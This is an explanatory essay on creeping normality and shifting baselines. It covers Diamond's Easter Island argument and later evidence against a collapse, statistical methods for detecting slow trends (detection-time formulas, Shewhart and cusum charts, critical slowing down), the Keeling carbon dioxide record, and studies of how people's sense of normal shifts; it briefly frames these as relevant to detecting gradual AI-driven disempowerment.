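# Creeping normality: why societies miss slow structural change, and how slow AI-driven change could be detected

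## What creeping normality means and where the idea comes from

Creeping normality, or creeping normalcy, is the acceptance of a large change because it comes in small steps, each close to what people already regard as normal. The same change would cause alarm if it came all at once. Writers use the idea to explain why people put up with vanishing forests, thinning soils, shrinking industries and weakening institutions. Some researchers now have a similar worry about artificial intelligence, which they call gradual disempowerment. They worry that humans will lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps.

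### Diamond's account

The geographer Jared Diamond gave the best-known statement of the idea in a prize lecture, *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003). He credited the phrase to politicians and included it in an account of four ways a group can fail. A group may not anticipate a problem, may not perceive it once it has arrived, may not try to solve it, or may try without success. Diamond put creeping normalcy in the second category, along with problems that nobody can see without instruments, such as poor soil under lush vegetation, and problems that managers overlook because they live far away.

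His definition has two parts. The first is a slow trend hidden by larger swings. In his illustration, temperatures rise by an average of 0.17 degrees a year, but one summer is three degrees warmer than the last and another is four degrees cooler, so it takes many years to see the trend. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) gives the real trend as much smaller, 0.13°C per decade over the previous fifty years, which is even harder to detect. The second part is a gradual change in what people consider normal. If each year is only slightly worse than the one before, their idea of a normal year worsens too, and decades may pass before someone realises how much better things used to be.

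These two parts of Diamond's account are different problems, though he did not separate them. Large swings can hide a trend from a careful observer who has good instruments but a short record. A sliding standard would hide even a perfectly smooth trend, because it depends on which past people compare the present with. A longer record helps with the swings, but it helps with the standard only if someone checks the early entries.

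Jared Diamond included the scheme in his book *Collapse* (2005). Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005) outlines the book's fourteenth chapter for students. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book also uses the term "landscape amnesia" for slow changes in local scenery. In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly had described a related change between generations, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome".

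### Small steps and how they add up

Suppose a town has 10,000 jobs and loses 2 percent of its remaining jobs each year. It loses 200 jobs in the first year and 196 in the second, because the 2 percent then applies to 9,800 jobs. The losses compound, meaning that each year's loss depends on how many jobs the earlier losses left. After *t* years the town has 10,000 × 0.98^*t* jobs, and it is down to half when *t* = ln 2 / −ln 0.98, or about 34 years.

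How large a decline looks depends on the baseline, the past state that people compare the present with. Someone who compares each year with the last finds a 2 percent loss every time. A comparison over ten years shows a loss of 18 percent. By year thirty-four, half the jobs have gone, but only a comparison with the starting date shows this. A fixed baseline stays tied to a stated date or level, while the informal baseline in people's heads tends to move.

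Real figures also vary in the short term around their trend, and this variation is called noise. If the town's yearly change averages minus 2 percent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, roughly one year in three brings a gain, which could be mistaken for a recovery.

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the number of jobs held or the depth of soil on a field. A flow is the amount added or removed over a period, such as by hiring or erosion. A flow can look modest and steady for decades while the stock runs down. When researchers can't observe something directly, they use an indicator, a quantity they measure repeatedly to show its state. For example, palm pollen in layers of lake mud is an indicator of how much palm forest once stood nearby.

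### Three failures under one name

People say "creeping normality" of at least three situations, and the differences matter for what anyone could have done.

Sometimes nobody detects the change because the record is too short or too noisy, or because no one is measuring the right thing. Diamond gives a clear example in the first farmers in Australia, who had no way to test the nutrients in their soil.

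Sometimes people detect the change but judge it normal because their baseline has moved. A clerk in the shrinking town may have thirty years of accurate job figures and still report that this year's loss is in line with the recent average.

Sometimes people recognise the change as a serious loss, but nobody acts. Diamond treated this as a separate step and thought it was perhaps the most common. He explained it mostly by people's interests. The few who gain from a bad situation gain a lot immediately, while the many who lose each lose a little, later on. Mining companies in Montana dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers until 1971 because no state law required them to clean up, and slow perception played little part.

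Better instruments would help with undetected change, and a fixed baseline would help with change that people have come to see as normal. Neither would have done much about the Montana mines, where the obstacle was that some people profited while others paid. The sections on soil loss, deindustrialization and institutional decay therefore sort their cases by these three failures. One case can involve all three, at different times or among different people.

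Much of what looks like a failure to notice slow change may be a failure to act on it. Olson cites a European Environment Agency review, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, of 88 cases, only four of which were genuine false alarms, and describes the rest as failures of policy and collective action that happened despite years or decades of warnings. But a collection of warnings leaves out harms that nobody noticed, so the review can't show how common those are.

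### Easter Island

The example that made the idea famous is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a small and very remote Pacific island. Palm forest covered it when Polynesian settlers arrived, but it was almost treeless when Dutch ships reached it in 1722. In *Easter Island's End*, an essay for the magazine *Discover*, Diamond (1995) asked what the islanders were thinking when they cut down the last palm. He answered that they never faced such a moment. In his account, people cleared one wood in a given year while young trees grew in an abandoned garden elsewhere. Only old people could have noticed a difference, by remembering their childhood, and their children could not picture what they described. When the last fruit-bearing palm fell, palms had long ago stopped mattering to the economy, and nobody would have noticed when the last small one was cut down.

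This was a conjecture. Diamond opened it with "I suspect", and he had no evidence of what the islanders saw or thought. The same passage also contains a rival explanation, in which people noticed the change but did not stop it. Diamond supposed that any islander who warned about the clearing would have lost out to the carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs whose positions depended on it. Eight years later, retelling his students' astonishment at the story, he leaned towards the view that the islanders had noticed: "It wasn't a subtle mistake", and they surely must have realised what the clearing would do to them.

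Since then, researchers have questioned whether the disaster happened. In the 2003 lecture, Diamond said that deforestation led to a collapse that killed 90 percent of the islanders. Hunt (2007), an archaeologist, argued that deforestation caused no population collapse. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, using 201 radiocarbon dates from 47 archaeological deposits. More people leave more datable material, so the number of dates from each period roughly indicates the size of the population. The team fitted four models of population growth, one without environmental effects and three in which forest cover, climate or both could affect growth. All four showed steady growth until Europeans arrived.

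Lima and colleagues had read the dates differently, finding population declines around 1430–1550 and 1640–1700. DiNapoli and colleagues argue that these are artefacts of converting radiocarbon years into calendar years. They also concede that their sample is too small to tell the four models apart, so forest loss may still have had a modest effect on population.

The genetic evidence is harder to dismiss. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who were very likely born before the slave raids and smallpox of the 1860s. A population crash leaves a lasting mark on the way genetic variants occur together in the survivors' descendants. The 15 genomes show one low point, about 28 generations before these people were born, roughly when settlers first reached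 the island. After that the population grew. The team then simulated histories with a second crash in the 1600s, and those in which only 10 to 50 percent of the people survived did not match the real genomes. These results allow for a mild dip but rule out the catastrophe in Diamond's lecture.

The genome result is also more persuasive because it comes from outside the original dispute. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, the two archaeologists most closely associated with the case against collapse, co-wrote the radiocarbon study but did not work on the genomes. *What really happened on Easter Island?* (Marshall, 2026) recounts that the mass deaths on Rapa Nui came after European contact, with disease, slave raiding and forced labour.

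Nobody disputes that Rapa Nui lost its palm forest. Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) reports an estimate of 15 million palms before people arrived around 1200, against a few isolated trees in 1722. Spread evenly, the loss would be about 29,000 palms a year, or 0.2 percent of the original forest, which is a very gradual change. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats*, argue that rats which came with the settlers ate the palm nuts and stopped the forest from growing back where people cleared it. Diamond had mentioned in 1995 that rats had gnawed every preserved nut. If rats caused much of the loss, it would have been harder to see than felling, because the old palms could stand for decades and look like a healthy forest after young ones had stopped replacing them.

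It is also unclear whether the islanders had anything to regret. Diamond thought the palms were ideal for canoes and valuable for food. Lipo told Marshall that they were useless for seagoing canoes, and DiNapoli and colleagues find no evidence that people ate much from them. In their view, clearing the palms made room for gardens, which the islanders covered with broken stone to raise the yield. If that is right, people replaced forest with farmland and did reasonably well as a result. Creeping normality requires a change that people would have rejected if they had seen all of it at once, and the Rapanui may not have rejected this one.

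The Easter Island example therefore illustrates how slow clearing might look to the people living through it, but it is not evidence that a society ever destroyed itself this way. That weakens Diamond's reply to Joseph Tainter. Tainter, who wrote *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, thought it unlikely that administrators would watch their resource base deteriorate and do nothing. Diamond answered that past societies plainly had done so, and Easter Island was his leading case. He also named societies that saw the danger of deforestation and managed their forests successfully, among them the Inca Empire, Tonga and eighteenth-century Japan. The forest loss they faced was presumably gradual too, so slowness alone does not stop people from noticing a change, and an explanation has to include other causes.

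### Boiling frogs and the 2–3 percent threshold

Creeping normality is often illustrated by a frog that sits in slowly heated water until it boils. When biologists warm the water by about one degree Celsius a minute to test a species' heat tolerance, healthy frogs become restless and try to get out. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz observed frogs that stayed put, but he had removed their brains. Some of his contemporaries reported that intact frogs also stayed still when heated much more slowly, but none of these experiments is evidence about how voters or governments behave.

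David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, made a more serious attempt to define how slow a change must be to go unnoticed. Olson, writing for the same institute, reports his suggestion that many social, economic and technological changes get little political or public attention if they run below roughly 2 to 3 percent a year. Global deforestation and US population growth, at about 1 percent, attract little attention, while college tuition and health care costs, which rise by more than 6 percent, make headlines.

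If the threshold were real, half of something important could disappear within a working life without ever becoming a political issue. Halving takes 34 years at a loss of 2 percent a year and 23 years at 3 percent.

But the estimate is untested. Olson's only data for it are those four examples, which would fit a threshold of 1.5 percent or 5 percent equally well, since none of them falls between 1 and 6 percent. He then says that slow problems fall below the threshold by definition, which makes it hard for any case to count against the idea. Some changes also have no meaningful rate in percent. The same warming, for example, is a different percentage in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

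In his own account, news coverage of climate change peaked in the mid-2000s, around Hurricane Katrina, the film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a major United Nations report. In 2010 the *New York Times* did not run a single lead item on it. The pace of warming does not explain this rise and fall. Dramatic events seem to have drawn the attention, and a slow change can go a long time without producing one. A test would take a large set of trends, record how fast and how erratically each one moved, and count how much notice it received. Until someone does that, 2 to 3 percent is a reasonable guess about where to start looking.

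## Slow trends hidden by year-to-year variation

Year-to-year variation can hide a slow trend even from someone who keeps perfect records and whose idea of normal never changes. Statisticians can calculate roughly how long the trend will stay hidden, and they have methods for finding it sooner. The same calculations show that variation can hide less change than people might expect.

### A trend with noise on top

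The simplest model of a slowly changing series is

value = start + trend × time + noise

Suppose the trend is a rise of 0.02 a year, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent from year to year. Only the ratio of noise to trend matters, and here the noise is five times as large as one year's trend.

The difference between any two years contains the noise of both, so its standard deviation is 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The trend adds only 0.02 from one year to the next, so the later year is lower than the earlier one 44 percent of the time, and the direction of the latest change is weak evidence of the trend. This is how hot and cool summers hide warming in Diamond's example. Over ten years the trend adds 0.2, and the later year is lower only about 8 percent of the time.

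Over fifteen years, someone who compared each year of this series with the one before would see about six declines, even though the underlying level kept rising. Comparing readings ten years apart is much better, but it uses only two readings, whereas fitting a straight line uses all of them.

### How long a trend takes to show

Detection time is how long a change must run before a given test finds it with a given reliability. A common test counts a trend as real if the slope of the fitted line is more than twice its standard error, which is the typical error in the slope caused by noise. When there is no trend, this test still finds one about 5 percent of the time.

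When a trend line is fitted to *n* yearly readings, the standard error of its slope is the noise σ divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the years from their midpoint. That sum is close to *n*³/12, so the standard error is about σ√12/*n*^1.5. It shrinks quickly because each new year adds a reading and lengthens the period the line covers.

The estimated slope itself scatters around the true one. To have a 90 percent chance of landing above two standard errors, the true trend must be about 3.3 standard errors in size. Setting the trend equal to 3.3 × σ√12/*n*^1.5 and solving for *n* gives

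*n* = (3.3 × √12 × σ/trend)^(2/3)

When the standard deviation of year-to-year variation is five times the annual trend, detecting the trend takes about 15 years. After only five years, the standard error of the fitted slope is 0.03, which is larger than the trend, and the fitted line has a one in four chance of sloping the wrong way.

By year 15 the series has risen by 0.3, three times the standard deviation of the noise. A trend half as steep would take about 24 years to detect, but the total rise by then would be only 0.24. So a slower trend takes longer to detect, but less change has accumulated by the time someone detects it. If the noise is independent from year to year, anyone who has kept the record and tests it will detect a change many times the size of the noise.

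Starting to measure before anyone suspects a change can also shorten the wait. The formula applies when the starting level has to be estimated from the same noisy readings as the slope. If many earlier measurements have already established that level, the standard error of the slope halves and the wait falls from 15 years to about nine.

The standard published treatment uses monthly data. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how many years of monthly readings it takes to find a trend in quantities such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. Their formula is

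*n* = [3.3 × σ/trend × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here σ is the noise in a single month, the trend is still per year, and φ is the autocorrelation, the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. If φ is zero, this formula differs from the yearly one only in lacking the √12, because there are twelve times as many readings. For σ/trend = 5, the wait is then 6.5 years, which matches their table.

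Monthly measurement often saves less than the eight years it appears to. The 6.5-year estimate assumes that each month's noise is independent, which would reduce the noise in a yearly average to only 0.03. In real series, a bad month tends to follow a bad month, so twelve monthly readings carry much less information than twelve independent ones. In Weatherhead and colleagues' table, the wait is 9.2 years if the autocorrelation φ is 0.5 and 12.8 years if it is 0.8. Autocorrelated noise also drifts up or down for a while and looks like a trend, so an analyst who ignores the autocorrelation will report trends that don't exist.

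The shrinking town in the previous section is an extreme case. Its jobs fell by an average of 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each year's change started from the previous year's total. The effect of a bad year therefore persists, and the noise accumulates along with the trend. The standard error of the average yearly change is 5/√*n*, so detection with the same reliability takes (3.3 × 5/2)², or about 68 years. By then roughly three-quarters of the jobs would be gone, which would be obvious without a test. But for most of those years it would be uncertain whether the town was in persistent decline or having a long run of bad luck, so people could keep hoping for a recovery without misreading the figures.

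Detection times also depend heavily on what people measure and where. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a trend of 5 percent per decade in surface ozone would take about 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania and about 56 years in Samoa. People can detect a small trend in one indicator sooner than a large trend in another if the first varies much less from year to year.

If a new instrument or site shifts the readings by an unknown amount halfway through the record, detecting a trend takes about 50 percent longer, because part of any apparent trend could come from the switch. Ignoring the shift is worse, since it can create a false trend or cancel a real one. Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while recovers much of the lost precision.

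These waiting times are rough estimates. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years, but the plausible range is 9 to 20 years when the autocorrelation is estimated from only two years of data. The formula also assumes a linear trend. Even so, Weatherhead and colleagues concluded that detecting most expected environmental changes takes several decades of good data. That is a reason not to expect a new indicator to reveal a trend within five years.

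### Control charts

The detection formula suits a single test on a finished record. People who monitor continuously repeat the test whenever a new figure arrives, and each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. Factory engineers have this problem with machines that slowly drift out of adjustment, and they use control charts to deal with it.

The oldest kind is the Shewhart chart. The user calculates the average and standard deviation from a period when the process was stable, then draws limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Any new reading outside the limits is a signal that the process may have changed. If the noise is normally distributed and the process hasn't changed, 0.27 percent of readings fall outside the limits by chance, according to *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010). The chart detects large jumps quickly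 but is poor at detecting small ones, because it uses only the latest reading.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead. His cumulative sum, or cusum, compares every reading with a fixed target. To watch for a rise:

1. Subtract the target from the reading and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Subtract an allowance, *k*, so that ordinary noise doesn't build up.
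3. Add the result to the running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Signal when the sum passes a limit, *h*.

A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects a fall. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says the best allowance, *k*, is half the shift the user wants to detect, so *k* is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an example with a target of 50, a standard deviation of 5, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The data are random numbers whose true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The table starts at the fourth reading, and the running sum after the third was 0.49.

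| Reading | Value | Deviation from target, in standard deviations | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (signal) |

The highest value in the example is reading 4, which came before the shift. It raised the sum, but the next few readings brought the sum back down. After the shift, every reading was lower than reading 4 but above the target, and the sum passed 5 at the twelfth reading, the fifth since the shift. A Shewhart chart of the same data would have given no signal, because no reading exceeded its upper limit of 65.

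Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before a signal. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The figures below come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, except those for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which come from the statistical software maker JMP.

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | Cusum (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
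|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cusum detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast and gives fewer false alarms. It is only slightly slower to detect large jumps, which is why many users run both charts. Very small shifts are hard to detect with either chart. With yearly data, the cusum would take more than a century on average to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

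Earlier warning brings more false alarms. Lowering the limit *h* from 5 to 4 cuts the average wait to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 8.4, but false alarms then come every 168 readings on average instead of every 465. Someone watching 100 separate yearly indicators would get a false alarm about every twenty months instead of about every five years. Where to set the limit, including for AI-driven change, depends on how harmful a missed change would be compared with a wasted investigation. Real series also tend to produce more false alarms than the published run lengths imply, because those figures assume independent noise, and autocorrelated noise produces long runs on one side of the target without any underlying change.

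The cusum detects slow trends because its target is fixed. In the series that rises by 0.02 a year, the average moves 0.2 standard deviations further from the target each year. The gap soon exceeds the allowance of 0.5, and the sum then grows faster and faster. If someone instead reset the target each year to the latest reading, the average deviation would stay at 0.2, below the allowance, and the sum would keep falling back to zero however long the rise went on.

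### Critical slowing down

Some researchers hope to use the noise to warn of tipping points, thresholds past which a system moves by itself into a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky. They reason that a stable system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it nears a tipping point, like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl that is getting flatter. This is called critical slowing down. Each reading then resembles the previous one more closely, so autocorrelation rises. New disturbances also arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones, so their effects add up and variance rises too. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) traces the approach to work by Dakos, Lenton, Scheffer and their colleagues in 2008 and 2009.

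If disturbances stay the same size, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), so it roughly quadruples as φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An increase that large should be noticeable, so an observer could in principle detect a coming problem while the average still looked normal.

In practice, the signal can be a false alarm or come too late. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that it can appear when no tipping point is near, because other things also make a series more variable or more sluggish. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* shows that in systems with several interacting parts, the usual indicators may rise only very close to the threshold. The delay is worse when conditions are changing quickly. According to *Predicting tipping points* (2026), at realistic rates of change the slowing may become detectable only long after the point of no return.

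Successful warnings found in past data are weaker evidence than they look, because a researcher who already knows when a system tipped can try different variables, filters and thresholds until a warning appears at the right time. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) cautions that signals chosen this way may give false alarms or miss future events.

Field results are mixed at best. Warning signs preceded one lake's shift to a murky, algae-rich state, but other studies found that the method had limited use on lake data and falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signal gave beekeepers no usable warning of a honey bee colony's collapse, even though hives should suit the method because a sensor can record their temperature continuously.

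Critical slowing down would be harder still to detect in social and economic statistics. Telling an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with 90 percent reliability takes about 340 readings before the change and 340 after it. A sensor can supply those in days, but a yearly statistic would need almost seven centuries. Many slow declines also don't involve a tipping point. A town that loses 2 percent of its jobs every year can empty out without crossing a threshold, so critical slowing down would give no warning.

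In *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), some of the method's developers argue that a warning should come with a time limit, so that others can check whether it was right. They also argue that users should weigh the consequences of acting on a false alarm against those of missing a real event. Until the method has a record of passing such checks, a plain test for a trend against a fixed baseline is the safer way to detect slow change.

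### The Keeling record

The best-known success in finding a slow trend is the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began in March 1958. Earlier measurements of carbon dioxide in the air had varied widely, and much of that variation came from the chemical methods and where the air was sampled. Keeling used a more accurate method and sampled air far from forests and cities, and he kept getting almost the same value, about 310 parts per million.

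With so little noise left, the trend showed quickly. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* reports that within a year or two Keeling had found a yearly cycle, caused by northern plants growing and decaying, and a steady rise underneath it. That fits the detection formula, which gives a wait of about 2.2 years when the monthly noise is as large as one year's trend, and a shorter wait when the noise is smaller.

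The yearly cycle could easily mislead someone who looked only at recent months. Carbon dioxide averaged a record of about 431 parts per million in April 2026, according to Scientific American's *Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere just hit a ‘depressing’ new record*. By July it had fallen to 429.12, according to *Trends in CO2*, a page kept by NOAA, the US agency that runs the observatory. That three-month fall of about 2 parts per million was larger than the rise of 1.25 since the previous July. Comparing July with July removes the cycle because it repeats each year.

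Roger Revelle, who brought Keeling to Scripps, favoured large CO2 surveys about every ten years. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau wanted continuous measurement, and Keeling arranged it. Scripps argues that a survey every decade or two would have left people asking whether the rise was a random fluctuation, or whether the later measurements were comparable with the earlier ones. Since 1974 NOAA has run its own measurements in parallel, which guards against an unnoticed shift in either set of instruments. In *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa*, published in Air & Space, the head of NOAA's programme says the two curves differ by less than the thickness of the plotted line.

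Carbon dioxide has risen by about 36 percent since the record began, or less than half a percent a year. Rejeski suggested that slow changes start to get attention at 2 to 3 percent a year, but the curve became famous despite rising much more slowly. By Scripps's account, it was getting serious attention only by the early 1970s, more than a decade after the rise was visible in the data. Emissions continued long after that, so a failure to detect the trend doesn't explain the delay in acting during those later decades.

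Keeling struggled to keep the measurements going almost from the start. Federal cuts threatened the work in 1963, and it stopped temporarily in 1964. He continued it with money from the National Science Foundation. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025) quotes his 1998 conclusion that environmental time series have "no particular priority in the funding world". In the 1970s and 1980s officials tried to move all such measurement to NOAA, and at one point the programme had to make two new discoveries a year as a condition of its funding.

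His son Ralph Keeling, who took over the programme, later lost the foundation's support. This halved his budget, from about $700,000 a year to $350,000, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. The magazine's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* then reported a private grant of $500,000 over five years, which replaced less than a third of the lost funding.

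In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cuts to NOAA that would close the Mauna Loa observatory, and its budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would again remove the observatory's funding. A long record is easy to cut because its value builds up slowly. Ending it saves money immediately, but the harm comes years later, when someone needs readings that can no longer be taken.

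## How the sense of normal shifts with experience and between generations

Daniel Pauly introduced shifting baseline syndrome in a one-page essay about his own profession, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that fisheries scientists measure losses against the stocks they found at the start of their careers. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become its standard. Recovery targets fall with each generation, even if every scientist has counted correctly. Pauly had no survey of what scientists believed. He wanted them to take old anecdotes more seriously, such as one about a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. Bluefin later vanished from those waters for decades.

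Shifting baseline syndrome now means the tendency of each generation, in any field, to take the conditions it first knew as normal. Kahn (2026), in *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, puts the baseline in childhood, earlier than Pauly did. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, people judge only by their own experience, and older people don't pass theirs on. In personal amnesia, people who lived through different conditions come to believe that things were always as they are now. An old fisher could correct generational amnesia by telling a young one about the tuna, but not if the old fisher has forgotten them too.

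The two kinds can hide changes of different speeds. If a fish stock falls by 2 percent a year, a scientist with a 35-year career sees it halve. After three such careers in a row, only 12 percent of the fish are left. None of the three scientists knows about the whole loss, but each would find a halving hard to miss. Generational amnesia alone therefore hides only changes that are slow compared with a working life. Whether people miss a change that takes ten or twenty years depends on how fast their own baselines move.

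### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how quickly people's sense of normal weather shifts. They assumed that people comment more on weather they find unusual. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a word list to identify tweets about the weather and checked the method by hand on 6,000 tweets.

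They then ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Each observation was one county in one week:

log(weather tweets) = effect of this year's temperature + effects of the temperatures in the same week of earlier years + controls

The model used temperatures going back 15 years, each measured as a departure from the county's 1981–1990 average for that week. It controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users, as well as permanent differences between counties, the normal seasons in each state and changes that affected the whole country in a given year. In effect, the regression compares places that had an equally unusual week but different weather in the years before.

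In the coldest quarter of the data, people tweeted more about the weather when it was colder than the 1980s average. But if the same week had also been cold between two and eight years earlier, they tweeted less. After more than five years of such cold, it no longer drew extra tweets. In hot and humid places, the extra tweets about heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people judge what weather is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on years two to four.

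People stopped commenting on weather that still bothered them. The team scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather, using two standard tools that rate how positive or negative the wording is. Extreme cold and humid heat made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. This is evidence against the explanation that people stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying warmer clothes or air conditioners. However, mood on Twitter would not reveal other kinds of adaptation, such as fewer deaths in heatwaves.

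The team applied this moving baseline to 40 climate simulations of the United States under a high-emissions scenario. Warming by 2100 is very large compared with 1981–2010, but the typical year is only slightly warm compared with the moving baseline, and 26 percent of years feel cooler than expected.

This is the best available measurement of how quickly a sense of normal shifts, but it measures what people mention. Someone can stop tweeting about the heat and still know that summers are hotter than they used to be. Twitter users are also not a random sample of Americans. Because the data cover less than three years, the researchers inferred the adjustment from differences between places and seasons instead of tracking the same people over time. The result for heat depends on leaving out drier places, where the estimates were too uncertain to show much. Moore and colleagues also limit their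 claim to average temperatures, and they expect people to get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily.

The moving baseline may affect what people believe as well as what they talk about. In a preliminary test, the team found that belief in climate change varied between counties with temperature relative to that baseline, even after accounting for each county's warming since the 1980s.

### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

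Suppose temperature rises steadily by 0.03 degrees a year, and people compare each year with the plain average of the years two to eight back. Those years are five years back on average, so the baseline is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 degrees below the present. The present year therefore looks 0.15 degrees warm both in year ten and in year fifty, when the true rise is 1.5 degrees.

In general, for a steady trend,

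apparent change = yearly trend × average age of the baseline

The total change so far doesn't appear in this formula, so people with a moving baseline perceive how fast things are changing but not how far they have changed. If the warming sped up to 0.06 degrees a year, it would soon look like 0.30 degrees. If it stopped in year fifty, the temperature would look completely normal within eight years, even though all 1.5 degrees of warming remained. If the temperature then began to fall as slowly as it had risen, people would soon find the years unusually cold, though they were still more than a degree warmer than at the start.

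Year-to-year variation makes this worse. With a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, about 24 percent of years would fall below the moving baseline, close to the 26 percent in the more detailed projection. The share would be the same in year fifty as in year ten. With half the trend and the same variation, about 36 percent of years would seem cool, so slower warming would be even harder to notice. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. A rise of 1.5 degrees is more than seven times the standard deviation, and any of the trend tests in the previous section would have detected the warming long before it reached that level.

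People can still notice a decline when their baseline moves, however. If residents of the town that loses 2 percent of its jobs each year judged jobs the way Americans seem to judge weather, employment would always seem about 10 percent below normal to them, and they would constantly feel that times were a bit hard. The 10 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how quickly people's baselines for jobs move.

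### Differences between old and young

Moore and colleagues did not compare age groups, so the tweets can't show whether generations differ. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) covers 73 studies from 30 countries that did. People of different ages reported what they considered normal for the environment, or how much they thought it had changed. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 13 gave an unclear result. In 55 of the other 64 (86 percent), older people remembered a richer environment or reported more change. If age made no difference, the share would be about half. The pattern was strongest for fisheries and other natural resources (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

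Soga and Gaston reached these figures by vote counting, which counts each measure once regardless of how many people took part, how small the difference between ages was, or whether that difference could be due to chance. The tally therefore shows the usual direction of the difference but not its size, which varied widely. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived a decline in their water was more than 70 percent lower among the young than among the old, while other studies found almost no gap.

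The underlying studies were also fairly weak, with an average quality score of 2.0 out of 5. Only half accounted for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain an age difference. Fisheries researchers who looked for the syndrome and didn't find it may not have published. About four-fifths of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others who live off the land or sea, so they provide little evidence about voters or officials.

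Even an accurately measured age gap would be hard to interpret. A 70-year-old who reports more change than a 25-year-old may have lived through more of it, and the younger person may know from books or grandparents what came before. Every study also used answers from a single point in time, so none could show a baseline moving.

Older people may also misremember the past. UC Santa Barbara's *Kids These Days* describes experiments on why adults think children are getting worse. Adults held this view even of intelligence, although test scores have risen from one generation to the next. The psychologist John Protzko attributes this to adults' faulty memories of their own youth. An age gap can therefore appear where nothing has declined. Soga and Gaston doubt that this had much effect on their result, because the environment was deteriorating in almost all the places studied. Older people were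 probably right that conditions had worsened, but they could still have exaggerated by how much.

Studies that compare people's beliefs with measured conditions are more informative, and their results are mixed. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of the syndrome in a UK survey about ten bird species. Three of the same researchers then questioned people who manage nature reserves for *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (2021). Experience made no significant difference to how many birds the managers thought there were, had been or should be. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might have revealed would have been too small to matter in practice. These managers resemble Pauly's fisheries scientists more than the farmers and fishers in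 most studies do, so the result casts some doubt on his original claim. Perhaps the managers consult bird counts and so rely less on memory.

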